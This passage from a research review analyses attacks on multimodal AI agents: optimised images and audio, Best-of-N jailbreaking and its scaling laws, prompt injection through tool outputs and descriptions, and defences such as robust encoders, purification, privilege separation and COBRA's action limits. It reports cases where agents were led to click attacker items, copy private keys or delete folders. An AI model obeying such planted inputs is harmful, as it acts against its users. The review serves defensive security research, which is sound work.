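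Transfer partly succeeded between very close relatives. Among models that started from identical weights and differed only in having extra training data, an image made for one raised the others' scores for harmful helpfulness from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Attacking eight close relatives together brought the score on most remaining relatives near its maximum, but had no effect on a model whose connector between encoder and language model had first been trained separately. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way image vectors enter the language model strongly affects transfer.

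They also suggest that images may offer too many degrees of freedom. A typical text attack chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, which gives about 346 nominal bits. Their images had 512×512 pixels and no limit on how much each pixel could change, which gives about 6.3 million bits. Making one model comply, or even eight, restricts only a few of those bits. The search can therefore exploit each model's peculiarities separately, without finding anything the models share. This would explain why attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

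The number of pixels cannot be the only reason for poor transfer, because attacks on image classifiers also have many pixels to work with and often transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues expected that better constraints or search methods might achieve transfer.

### What transfers to closed models

Later attacks do transfer to commercial models, but their goal is easier. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered a source picture so that a model would describe a different picture, the target. They moved the source's features towards the target's in eight open image encoders at once, with the alteration limited to 16/255. To decide which regions to alter most, they covered parts of the picture and observed how an open model, Qwen3-VL, changed its answers. They never queried the commercial models while building the attack.

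The table shows results for 100 pairs of pictures. An attack counted as a success if the descriptions of the altered picture and the target had a similarity score of at least 0.3 out of 1. The last two columns show how often the altered picture's description mentioned or implied keywords chosen for the target.

| Closed model | Attack succeeded | At least one keyword | All three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
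| GPT-5 | 93% | 88% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 81% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 73% | 10% |

The attacker usually controls the gist of the description but not its details. Allowing the attacker 121 queries to the target model per picture raised success by only four to six percentage points. An earlier method, M-Attack, succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 but only 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a high rate on one closed model is little evidence of a high rate on another. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also steers commercial models' answers to the prompt "Describe this image", and calls transfer particularly difficult when the attacker wants a specific result.

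These pictures have about 759,000 nominal bits, some 2,000 times as many as the 20-token text attack, so an attack can transfer even when it involves many free choices. The attacker's goal probably matters more than the number of choices. All image encoders learn to recognise ducks and boats, so features that eight of them classify as a boat are likely to be classified the same way by a ninth. Whether a system complies with a harmful request depends on its language model and connector. These vary more between systems, and an attacker can't learn about them from the encoders alone.

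Even an attacker who has the right encoder can disrupt a description much more easily than choose a new one. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked the encoders of four open models, using their weights. With pixel changes of up to about 13/255, the description stopped matching the original picture at least 93% of the time in every model. When the attack tried to make the description match a randomly chosen target picture, it succeeded 41% of the time on the weakest model and 2% on the strongest. The search ran for only 50 steps, so a longer one might narrow the gap.

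### From a description to an action

An agent's software has to turn the model's reply into an action. Typically, the software labels each clickable item on the page, the model replies with an explanation and a label, and the software extracts the label and clicks that item. With full access to the agent's code and model, Han and colleagues optimised a picture so that the agent would click the attacker's item. They varied the picture's position and the items around it during the search, because the attacker cannot know in advance which label the item will get.

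On 2,250 shopping and booking tasks, the agents clicked the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average. In every task, the same agent had chosen a different item when the picture was unaltered. The agents used older open models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. In one set of tests run to the end of the task, 90.0% of attacks got the agent to click the item, and 86.9% also led to a completed purchase or booking.

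Choosing one of a handful of items takes only a few bits, and the attack worked better when it didn't try to control the model's whole reply. It succeeded 70.4% of the time when the search targeted every token of the reply, about 88 on average, and 91.9% of the time when it targeted only the tokens that the software acts on, about 10 on average. Success was lowest on home-service sites, at 69% to 80%. Pictures on those sites are often smaller, which gives the attacker fewer pixels to change, but users there also tend to ask for qualities that a picture doesn't show, such as experience.

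| Model under attack | Clicks on the attacker's item |
|---|---|
| The model used in the search | 91.9% on average |
| A close relative, such as a newer version | 81% to 94% |
| A model with a different architecture | 4.5% to 24% |

The altered pictures made the attacker's command more probable in all the models with different architectures, but usually not enough to change what the agent clicked. Operators who run an agent on an open model, or on a modified version of one, therefore give outsiders nearly the full power of a white-box attacker. Attackers lose most of that power when the weights are secret and the model comes from an unfamiliar family. They might still be able to use transfer that changes the model's descriptions, for example by making a product photo look to the agent like what the user asked for.

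It is harder to make an agent run an exact command than to make it click something. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) optimised a 700×500-pixel region of a web page to make agents type a chosen command into a terminal, such as one that copies the user's private key or deletes a folder. They attacked five open models, each with a patch optimised on that model. In offline tests, the models produced the full target text 84.5% of the time. In 600 runs with working agents, the software recognised the intended action 47.0% of the time, and the command took effect 20.3% of the time. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the patch stayed in a fixed position and the user's task required opening a terminal.

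Hiding the attack also reduces its transfer to other models. *MIRAGE* (2026), which hides perturbations in small areas of a web page, describes this trade-off and accepts limited transfer to keep the perturbations inconspicuous.

### Repeated random variation

Attackers can also do without gradients and surrogates. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a program randomly changes a harmful request and submits each version until the model complies. For text, it scrambles letters and capitals. For images, it draws the words of the request in random fonts, colours and positions. For sound, it changes the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of a spoken request.

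With up to 10,000 versions of each request, the method got harmful answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 0.6% of the time. With 7,200 attempts per request, text attacks on GPT-4o succeeded for 87% of requests and image attacks for 56%, while audio attacks on the speech version of the model succeeded for 71%. With the same number of attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, audio attacks succeeded for 59% of requests, about ten points more than text attacks, and image attacks succeeded for 25%.

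Picking one success out of 10,000 attempts gives an attacker at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, of control over the output. That can be enough to bring out a rare behaviour, but it is less than the number of bits needed to specify a single random token. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted the successful prompts, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time, so the method relies partly on chance in the model's sampling.

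The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on how much requests vary in difficulty. If each attempt at one request succeeds with probability p, the probability that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. Averaged over many requests, the failure rate falls more slowly, because the hardest requests remain when the easy ones are gone. Hughes and colleagues found that the share of requests broken, S, roughly followed a power law,

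−log S = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When S is close to one, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests that still resist. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text predicted the result at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Two studies from 2026 dispute how far this law extends. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that the failure rate after k attempts is approximately

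Ck^(−ν)e^(−μk).

The power law holds when μ is zero, which happens if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. In the experiments, small models followed the power law on plain requests but showed the exponential factor on requests with attack strings optimised with GCG. A stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, followed the power law even under attack.

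Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent isn't fixed. If a request's difficulty is the negative logarithm of its average chance of success per attempt, and difficulties follow a bell curve, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. Biroli also offers another explanation for the exponential factor. A benchmark contains a limited number of requests, and once only the hardest is left, failures must fall exponentially, as they do for any single request. On five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, a formula fitted to at most 100 variations predicted success at 10,000. Most of these tests added random noise to embeddings, which an outsider can't do, but random changes to characters gave the same pattern.

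Some of the original data fit a rising exponent. The curve for GPT-4o bent towards faster success than the power law predicts, and forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. Optimised strings make the hardest request easier, which could also bring on the exponential phase of a finite benchmark sooner, so Halder and colleagues' findings do not rule out Biroli's explanation. Repeating the experiment with benchmarks of different sizes would test that explanation, since a larger benchmark should delay the exponential phase. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a few attempts underestimates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

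Best-of-N suits users who attack a model directly, because they see each answer and can try again immediately. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost about $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. Someone who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit and may never see the outcome, so 10,000 attempts may be impractical.

### The same attack through different channels

Where text enters an agent can matter as much as its content. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical malicious instructions in either a tool's output or its description. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

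Moving the instructions between tool outputs and descriptions changed which model was safer in 35 of the 78 pairs (44.9%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so knowing which model is safer in one place barely helps predict which is safer in the other. Gemini 3 Flash followed the instructions 8.8% of the time in tool outputs and 74.6% of the time in descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. The attacker has the same number of nominal bits in both places, so the difference must come from how each model learned to treat the two places.

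Such extreme cases are rare. Testing only tool outputs missed 1.4 percentage points of risk for the median model. The average was 9.1 points, mostly because of two models. Many of the swaps could therefore involve models with similar rates. The instructions were also fixed in advance, and the differences between places might be smaller for an attacker who adapted the instructions to each one.

Results for images and text also depend on the model. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used 363 harmful scenarios, each written once as text alone and once as text with a picture. Human raters scored the replies for harm, and any rating above the lowest counted as a successful attack. The table shows the English results, with earlier results for each developer's previous model.

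| Model | Text alone | Text with picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% |

GPT-4o was clearly more vulnerable to text than to pictures, while Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to pictures. For their successors, the difference is about one percentage point, too small to say that either input is more effective. With Mexican Spanish prompts, text attacks worked slightly better than picture attacks on Qwen Omni, the reverse of the English result. People wrote the prompts and chose ordinary pictures, so the comparison covers content the models can read and recognise, not optimised pixels.

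### Rates for current agents

Developers now publish how often agents follow planted instructions, and the rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99%. The measured 63% is much lower, which suggests that some scenarios are far harder than others, as in the Best-of-N results.

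Attack success rates also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On a general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of planted instructions.

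Each of these rates covers a whole surface, such as a browser or a desktop. A screenshot can contain both readable instructions and optimised pixels, so a single rate doesn't show how well the model resists each. Han and colleagues tested both on the same agents. A written instruction to click the attacker's item succeeded 5% to 10% of the time, while optimised pixels succeeded 85% to 96% of the time.

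That comparison strongly favoured the picture. Han and colleagues used the model's gradients to optimise the picture, while the written instruction followed a fixed template. Better searches for adversarial text have repeatedly succeeded against models that had seemed to resist text attacks. The agents also ran on open models that are several years old. A fairer test would give both attackers the same access to a current agent and the same amount of computation, and would count only the actions the agent carried out.

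## Which defences should come first?

An attacker can force an action of surprisal h if they can set at least χh nominal bits of the channel's input, where χ is the number of nominal bits needed per bit of surprisal. Defenders can reduce the number of bits that reach the model, raise χ, deny attackers access to the channel or to the weights they need to search for an attack, or limit the harm a successful attack does.

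A defence has to hold against attackers who know about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against text attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks tuned to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 participants, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences work through the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks that weren't tuned to these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while tuned attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

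### Fewer usable bits

Shrinking, compressing or cleaning an image removes some of the detail that carries an attack, but the bit counts suggest that a defender would have to remove a great deal. In the image experiments, χ was at most about 3,000, so an attacker needs at most about 120,000 bits to force an action with a surprisal of 40 bits. A 336×336 image at 8/255 gives the attacker 1.38 million bits, and halving its width and height still leaves 345,000. An agent that reads small print on a screen can't lose much more resolution than that.

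JPEG compression removes fine detail that people hardly notice. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), image attacks transferred from other models still succeeded 29.39% of the time on average after JPEG compression. Diffusion purification, a stronger filter, adds noise to the picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's perturbation. After purification, attacks on the open model OpenFlamingo still succeeded 54.0% of the time.

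To optimise an attack through a filter, the attacker needs gradients through it. A common shortcut runs the real filter forwards but computes the gradients as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the shortcut works on JPEG compression and blurring because they barely alter a clean picture. Diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean pictures, so the shortcut works much less well on them.

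The alternative is to compute gradients through every step of the purifier, which is slow but possible. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a nine-step purifier. The attack on 64 pictures took two days on two data-centre processors and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, though the purifier's own randomness may have caused some of the errors. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a higher estimate, about 46.84%, for purifiers under attacks with full gradients. Defenders can easily overestimate such defences. *CLIPure* (2025), which purifies image vectors instead of pixels, reports that its own adaptive test failed to carry gradients through the purification steps, which hid the defence's weakness. Purification also requires the defender to run a generative model on every picture.

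Adding random noise to images takes far fewer resources than specially training an encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested it on LLaVA, which strong attacks had made almost useless. The noise restored performance to about the level of models with specially trained encoders and did little harm on clean images. It still helped when the attacker optimised over many noisy copies, but it did not hold against attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Audio compression is also weak against such attackers, since they can put the perturbation into the frequencies that codecs preserve.

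### Turning pictures and sound into tokens

Some models replace each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so the language model receives only tokens. This could make the attacker's search as hard as it is for text, because gradients can't pass through the replacement step, but it still leaves the attacker enough capacity. Meta's Chameleon turns a picture into 1,024 tokens. If the list has 16,384 entries, each token holds 14 bits and the picture holds 14,336. That is about a hundredth of the bits in a 336×336 picture at 8/255, but as many as about 920 text tokens hold. At the resistance Fort measured for text, forcing a 40-bit action takes only about 330 bits.

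Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got round the tokenizing step by training a small network to approximate it smoothly. With that network in place of the tokenizer, optimised pictures made Chameleon answer about 70% of harmful requests, compared with 63.8% for a text search with GCG, and took about a third of the compute. But anyone attacking a deployed model has to go through the real tokenizer, which cut the success rate of one version of the attack to 47.5% and the other to zero. The second version probably failed because it had found vectors that match no entry in the tokenizer's list. Tokenizing thus removed the picture's advantage over text, at least against this search. Better tuning might raise the success rate, since the search was sensitive to its settings and changing one of them cut 47.5% to 7.8%.

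Later attacks did much better. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) computed gradients as if the rounding step did nothing. With changes of up to 2/255, they reduced the average accuracy of the UniTok tokenizer on three sets of photographs from 84.1% to zero. An attack that used only the tokenizer's encoder needed less computation and did nearly as well in most of their tests. Causing a misclassification is easier than dictating text, but they also show altered photographs that made a language model ask for money to be sent to a particular account.

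SpeechGPT, which turns sound into tokens, had resisted attacks on the waveform better than other audio models. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, searched its tokens instead, trying replacements one position at a time and using the model's loss values but no gradients. They then adjusted the sound until it produced the chosen tokens. The attack succeeded on 89% of forbidden questions, compared with 23% when a synthetic voice asked them directly. This shows that a search designed for tokens can get round them, but not that they offer no protection, because getting an answer is easier than dictating exact text.

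### Higher resistance

Adversarial training can raise χ by making the model respond less to each change, and h by making the harmful action less likely to begin with. Training the encoder gives the best results for images. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA several different encoders and attacked each version with changes of up to 8/255. The table shows averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions.

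| Version of LLaVA | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Correct answers, clean | Correct answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

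FARE retrains an existing encoder but keeps its vectors close to the original ones, so it works with models already in use. Encoders trained without this constraint can be much more robust, but the developer then has to retrain the multimodal model around them. When an attacker tried to force a particular caption, the standard model failed nearly every time, and FARE also mostly failed at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The more robust encoders suppressed these attacks.

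Robust encoders have two drawbacks for agents that read screens. First, they read text slightly less well. On questions about text in pictures, accuracy was 42.9% with the standard encoder, 39.0% with the best robust encoder of the same size and 31.0% with FARE. Under attack, the best robust encoder's accuracy fell to 16.4%. Second, they are trained to resist only faint changes to an image. Someone who supplies a product photo to an unsupervised agent may not need to keep the changes faint, and a small square with no limit on its colour values can force the model to output a whole sentence.

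The same training works on tokenizers. Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained UniTok's encoder without changing the language model. Accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255 rose from 6.4% to 39.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 66.9% to 59.1%. Retraining the tokenizer takes less compute than retraining the language model, which has far more parameters.

For text, Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer attack examples to become robust, but more compute. Training against changes to activations looks less encouraging. Mishra and colleagues tested one model with such training, and steering still usually worked on it. Audio has received less attention than images. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio.

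### Does robustness carry over between channels?

A defence trained on text attacks sometimes also protects against image attacks if it acts on activations that every channel influences. Circuit Breakers is a training method that disrupts the activations leading to harmful answers. Rando and colleagues trained Chameleon with it on text attacks alone, then optimised new pictures against the protected model. The success rates of their two picture attacks fell from 71.3% to zero and from 70.0% to 3.8%, while that of GCG, a text attack, fell from 63.8% to 10.0%. But Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including Circuit Breakers, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks, so its protection isn't reliable even for text.

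Defences closer to the input carry over less well from one type of attack to another. When Sakib and colleagues repeated the user's request, the success rate of attacks through tool outputs fell from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions, which are also text, rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. Malik and colleagues found that a warning in the prompt about altered pictures hardly helped unless the encoder was already robust. With a standard encoder, adversarial training of the language model cut the caption score on clean pictures from 100.3 to 54.8 and left performance under attack at zero. The language model apparently can't repair vectors that an attacker has distorted through the encoder.

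### Less access

Keeping a model's weights private forces attackers to develop attacks on other models or query the target repeatedly. Images optimised to make an agent click something mostly fail on models with a different architecture, but attacks that only change how a model interprets an image transfer much better, even to commercial models.

A secret language model offers less protection if its encoder is public. Ziv and colleagues forced spoken commands on an audio model using only its encoder, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues redirected captions using only the tokenizer. Developers who rely on secrecy therefore need to keep both the model and its encoder private, which means training their own encoder or at least substantially altering a public one. Small changes may not be enough, because attacks often transfer between closely related encoders. Secrecy also does little against written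 instructions, which attackers can write without gradients.

If a text service's customers don't use vector inputs, the service loses nothing by refusing them from outsiders. The worst-case benefit is large, because an attacker can use one Llama-3.1-8B embedding to control hundreds of times as many bits of output as one text token holds.

Systems that store or exchange vectors need another approach. The sender can attach a cryptographic code computed from the vectors and a secret key, and the receiver can reject any vectors that don't match the code. This detects changes made in storage or transit, but a compromised sender can produce a valid code for malicious vectors. The receiver can avoid that risk by accepting only text and computing the vectors itself, but it must then repeat the computation that sharing was supposed to save, and the text may still contain an attacker's instructions.

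Integrity checks can block attacks that change a tool's description after the user has approved it. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) stored a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved description. Any later change blocks the tool until the user approves it again. Four of five attacks that altered a description succeeded without the check, and none succeeded with it. The check doesn't establish whether the description was safe when the user first approved it, and it interrupts the user after every legitimate update.

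### Less consequence

The most direct way to limit harm is to take tools away. Sakib and colleagues tested a filter that withholds tools the task doesn't seem to need, and no attacks through tool outputs or tool descriptions succeeded. But the agents then completed only 27.1% of their ordinary tasks, down from 64.6%.

Separating privileges keeps more of the agent's usefulness. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used two models. A planner, which never sees the screen, reads the user's request and writes a complete program with branches for different situations. A second model looks at the screen and answers queries from the program, such as whether a login page is open or where a button is, but it can't add steps.

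This protection doesn't depend on χ. An attacker who could dictate every word the second model produced still couldn't add an action to the program, however many input bits they used, because the planner wrote all the actions before anyone outside could influence it.

The planner has to plan for every possibility in advance, so its programs are long, averaging about 40 branches. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, the new design completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. However, a small open model did better with a strong planner than on its own.

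### Harm within the permitted actions

An attacker can still choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Nearly every plan for a web task includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the same limit for groups of agents, where untrusted data can determine which planned request one agent sends to another.

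An attacker needs very little control to make the agent take a wrong branch. If the second model would wrongly answer yes to a question one time in a thousand, that answer has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Even at a χ of 3,000, forcing it takes 30,000 bits of input, about 2% of the bits available in a 336×336 picture at 8/255. Foerster and colleagues also had other models cross-check the screen, which raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent, but an advertisement with optimised pixels still got past the check.

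Shortening the list of permitted actions doesn't make the remaining ones harder to force, and it can make them easier. Let P(S) be the total probability that the model gives to permitted actions. If the software rejects everything else and lets the model try again, a permitted action with surprisal h now has surprisal

h′ = h + log₂ P(S).

P(S) is at most one, so h′ is never larger than h. If the permitted actions have a total probability of one in a thousand, a harmful action among them with an h of 40 bits has an h′ of about 30 bits. An agent that can only approve or reject payments has just two permitted actions, but one of them is dangerous.

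The risk therefore depends on the worst thing a permitted action can do. Zingrillo and colleagues built COBRA to limit this. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the planner lists which sites, operations and values each branch may use. A separate program then checks every web request and tool call against these limits. On the researchers' own benchmark of branch steering, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against Foerster and colleagues' design. None of the 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded. On the same tasks without attacks, COBRA kept 97% of the performance of Foerster and colleagues' design.

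COBRA's limits hold even if the attacker completely fools the model that reads the screen, so a better pixel attack wouldn't defeat them. An attacker would have to find limits that are too loose. The planner wrote correct limits in 28 of the 30 cases checked, and in one of the other two, the limits would have allowed an unauthorised action.

The limits also have to be detailed. When COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. In one, the user wants to comment on a software project, and the attack instead adds a key that gives someone access to the code on the same site. COBRA stopped all 14 once it had a list of the site's operations. But few sites may publish such a list, and an automatic tool found every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 web tasks. The checks also can't detect some harms, such as an offensive comment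 sent through the proper form.

COBRA's effect on task completion depends on the models used. With GPT-5 as the planner and a small open model reading the screen, COBRA completed 36.8% of 361 computer tasks within five attempts, compared with 23.5% for the small model alone. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, it completed 38.8%, compared with 51.0% for an unrestricted agent using the same model.

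Asking the user is another way to limit harm. COBRA asks when a request leaves out an important detail, such as a delivery address, that only untrusted content could supply. In a test with 11 such requests, it completed ten when the user typed the missing detail. When the user told it to use the address on file, it completed none but stopped safely every time. Confirmation works best if the software shows the exact request it is about to send, because a summary from the model that read the untrusted content could repeat the attacker's version.

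### Text first or continuous channels first?

The first defence for any agent that can take harmful or irreversible actions should be limits on those actions, since these work whichever type of input the attacker uses.

The argument for starting with continuous channels is that they give an attacker the most control. Han and colleagues tried optimised pixels and a written instruction on the same agents, and the pixels worked far more often. People can't easily spot the altered pixels, and filters that look for improbable text may miss them too, because Rando and colleagues found that their attack pictures produced token sequences that were more predictable to the model than those of ordinary pictures.

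However, an attacker doesn't need most of this control. A rough estimate from Fort's measurements suggests that about 21 text tokens can supply a 40-bit action. Han and colleagues' comparison also gave pixel attacks an advantage, since only they used the agents' weights.

One argument for defending text first is that anyone can post a review or send an e-mail, and the same words often work on many models. Rando and colleagues tested attacks built on Chameleon against a newer version of LLaVA. Optimised text raised the success rate from 8.8% to as much as 41.3%, while optimised images raised it only to 10.0%. Attackers can also plant instructions as writing in an image or as speech, so training a model to ignore planted instructions may help in several channels.

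For most services, text is the more urgent problem because many more people can exploit it. Further work on text may bring less than a first effort on image defences, since Claude Opus 5 already withstood every attack in its browser tests and attackers can switch channels once text stops working. But success rates against other agents rose steeply with repeated attempts, and the results of Nasr and colleagues give reason to distrust low rates measured with fixed attacks. The order of priority changes when outsiders have the weights or can supply vectors.

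A **text-only service** has no image or audio inputs to defend, and its operator should refuse embedding and activation vectors. If the service uses tools, limiting those tools comes first and training the model to resist planted instructions comes second. If it only answers questions, the attacker is usually the user, who can try repeatedly. The first defences are then training the model to refuse harmful requests and capping repeated attempts. The cap isn't enough on its own, because GPT-4o complied with half of the harmful requests within 100 attempts at each.

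For an agent that reads screenshots, limits on individual requests should come first, because either a fake notice or an altered picture can steer the agent. If the agent uses an open model or a public encoder, a robust encoder should come second, since outsiders can optimise pictures against the agent almost as well as the operator could. If the model and encoder are both private, resistance to written instructions should come second. Pictures that transfer to private models mostly make the agent misidentify what is on the screen, but that could still lead it to buy the wrong product, so the limits should cover prices and recipients as well as sites.

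**Open-weight and vector-sharing systems.** Developers who publish a model can't later cut off attackers' access to its gradients, so they have the strongest reason to harden continuous channels first. Releasing the model with a robust encoder benefits every operator, but it can't stop people who run the model themselves from editing its activations directly. Where agents exchange vectors, operators should authenticate the sender, or have the receiver compute its own vectors from text, before trying any defensive training. The receiving agent's actions still need limits, because authentication can't detect a compromised sender.

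The order of defences for private screenshot agents is the least certain. It depends on evidence that attacks meant to trigger a specific action transfer poorly between models, which researchers have measured mostly on older open models. If someone built images that reliably made current closed models click or type what the attacker chose, robust encoders would come before text defences for these agents too.
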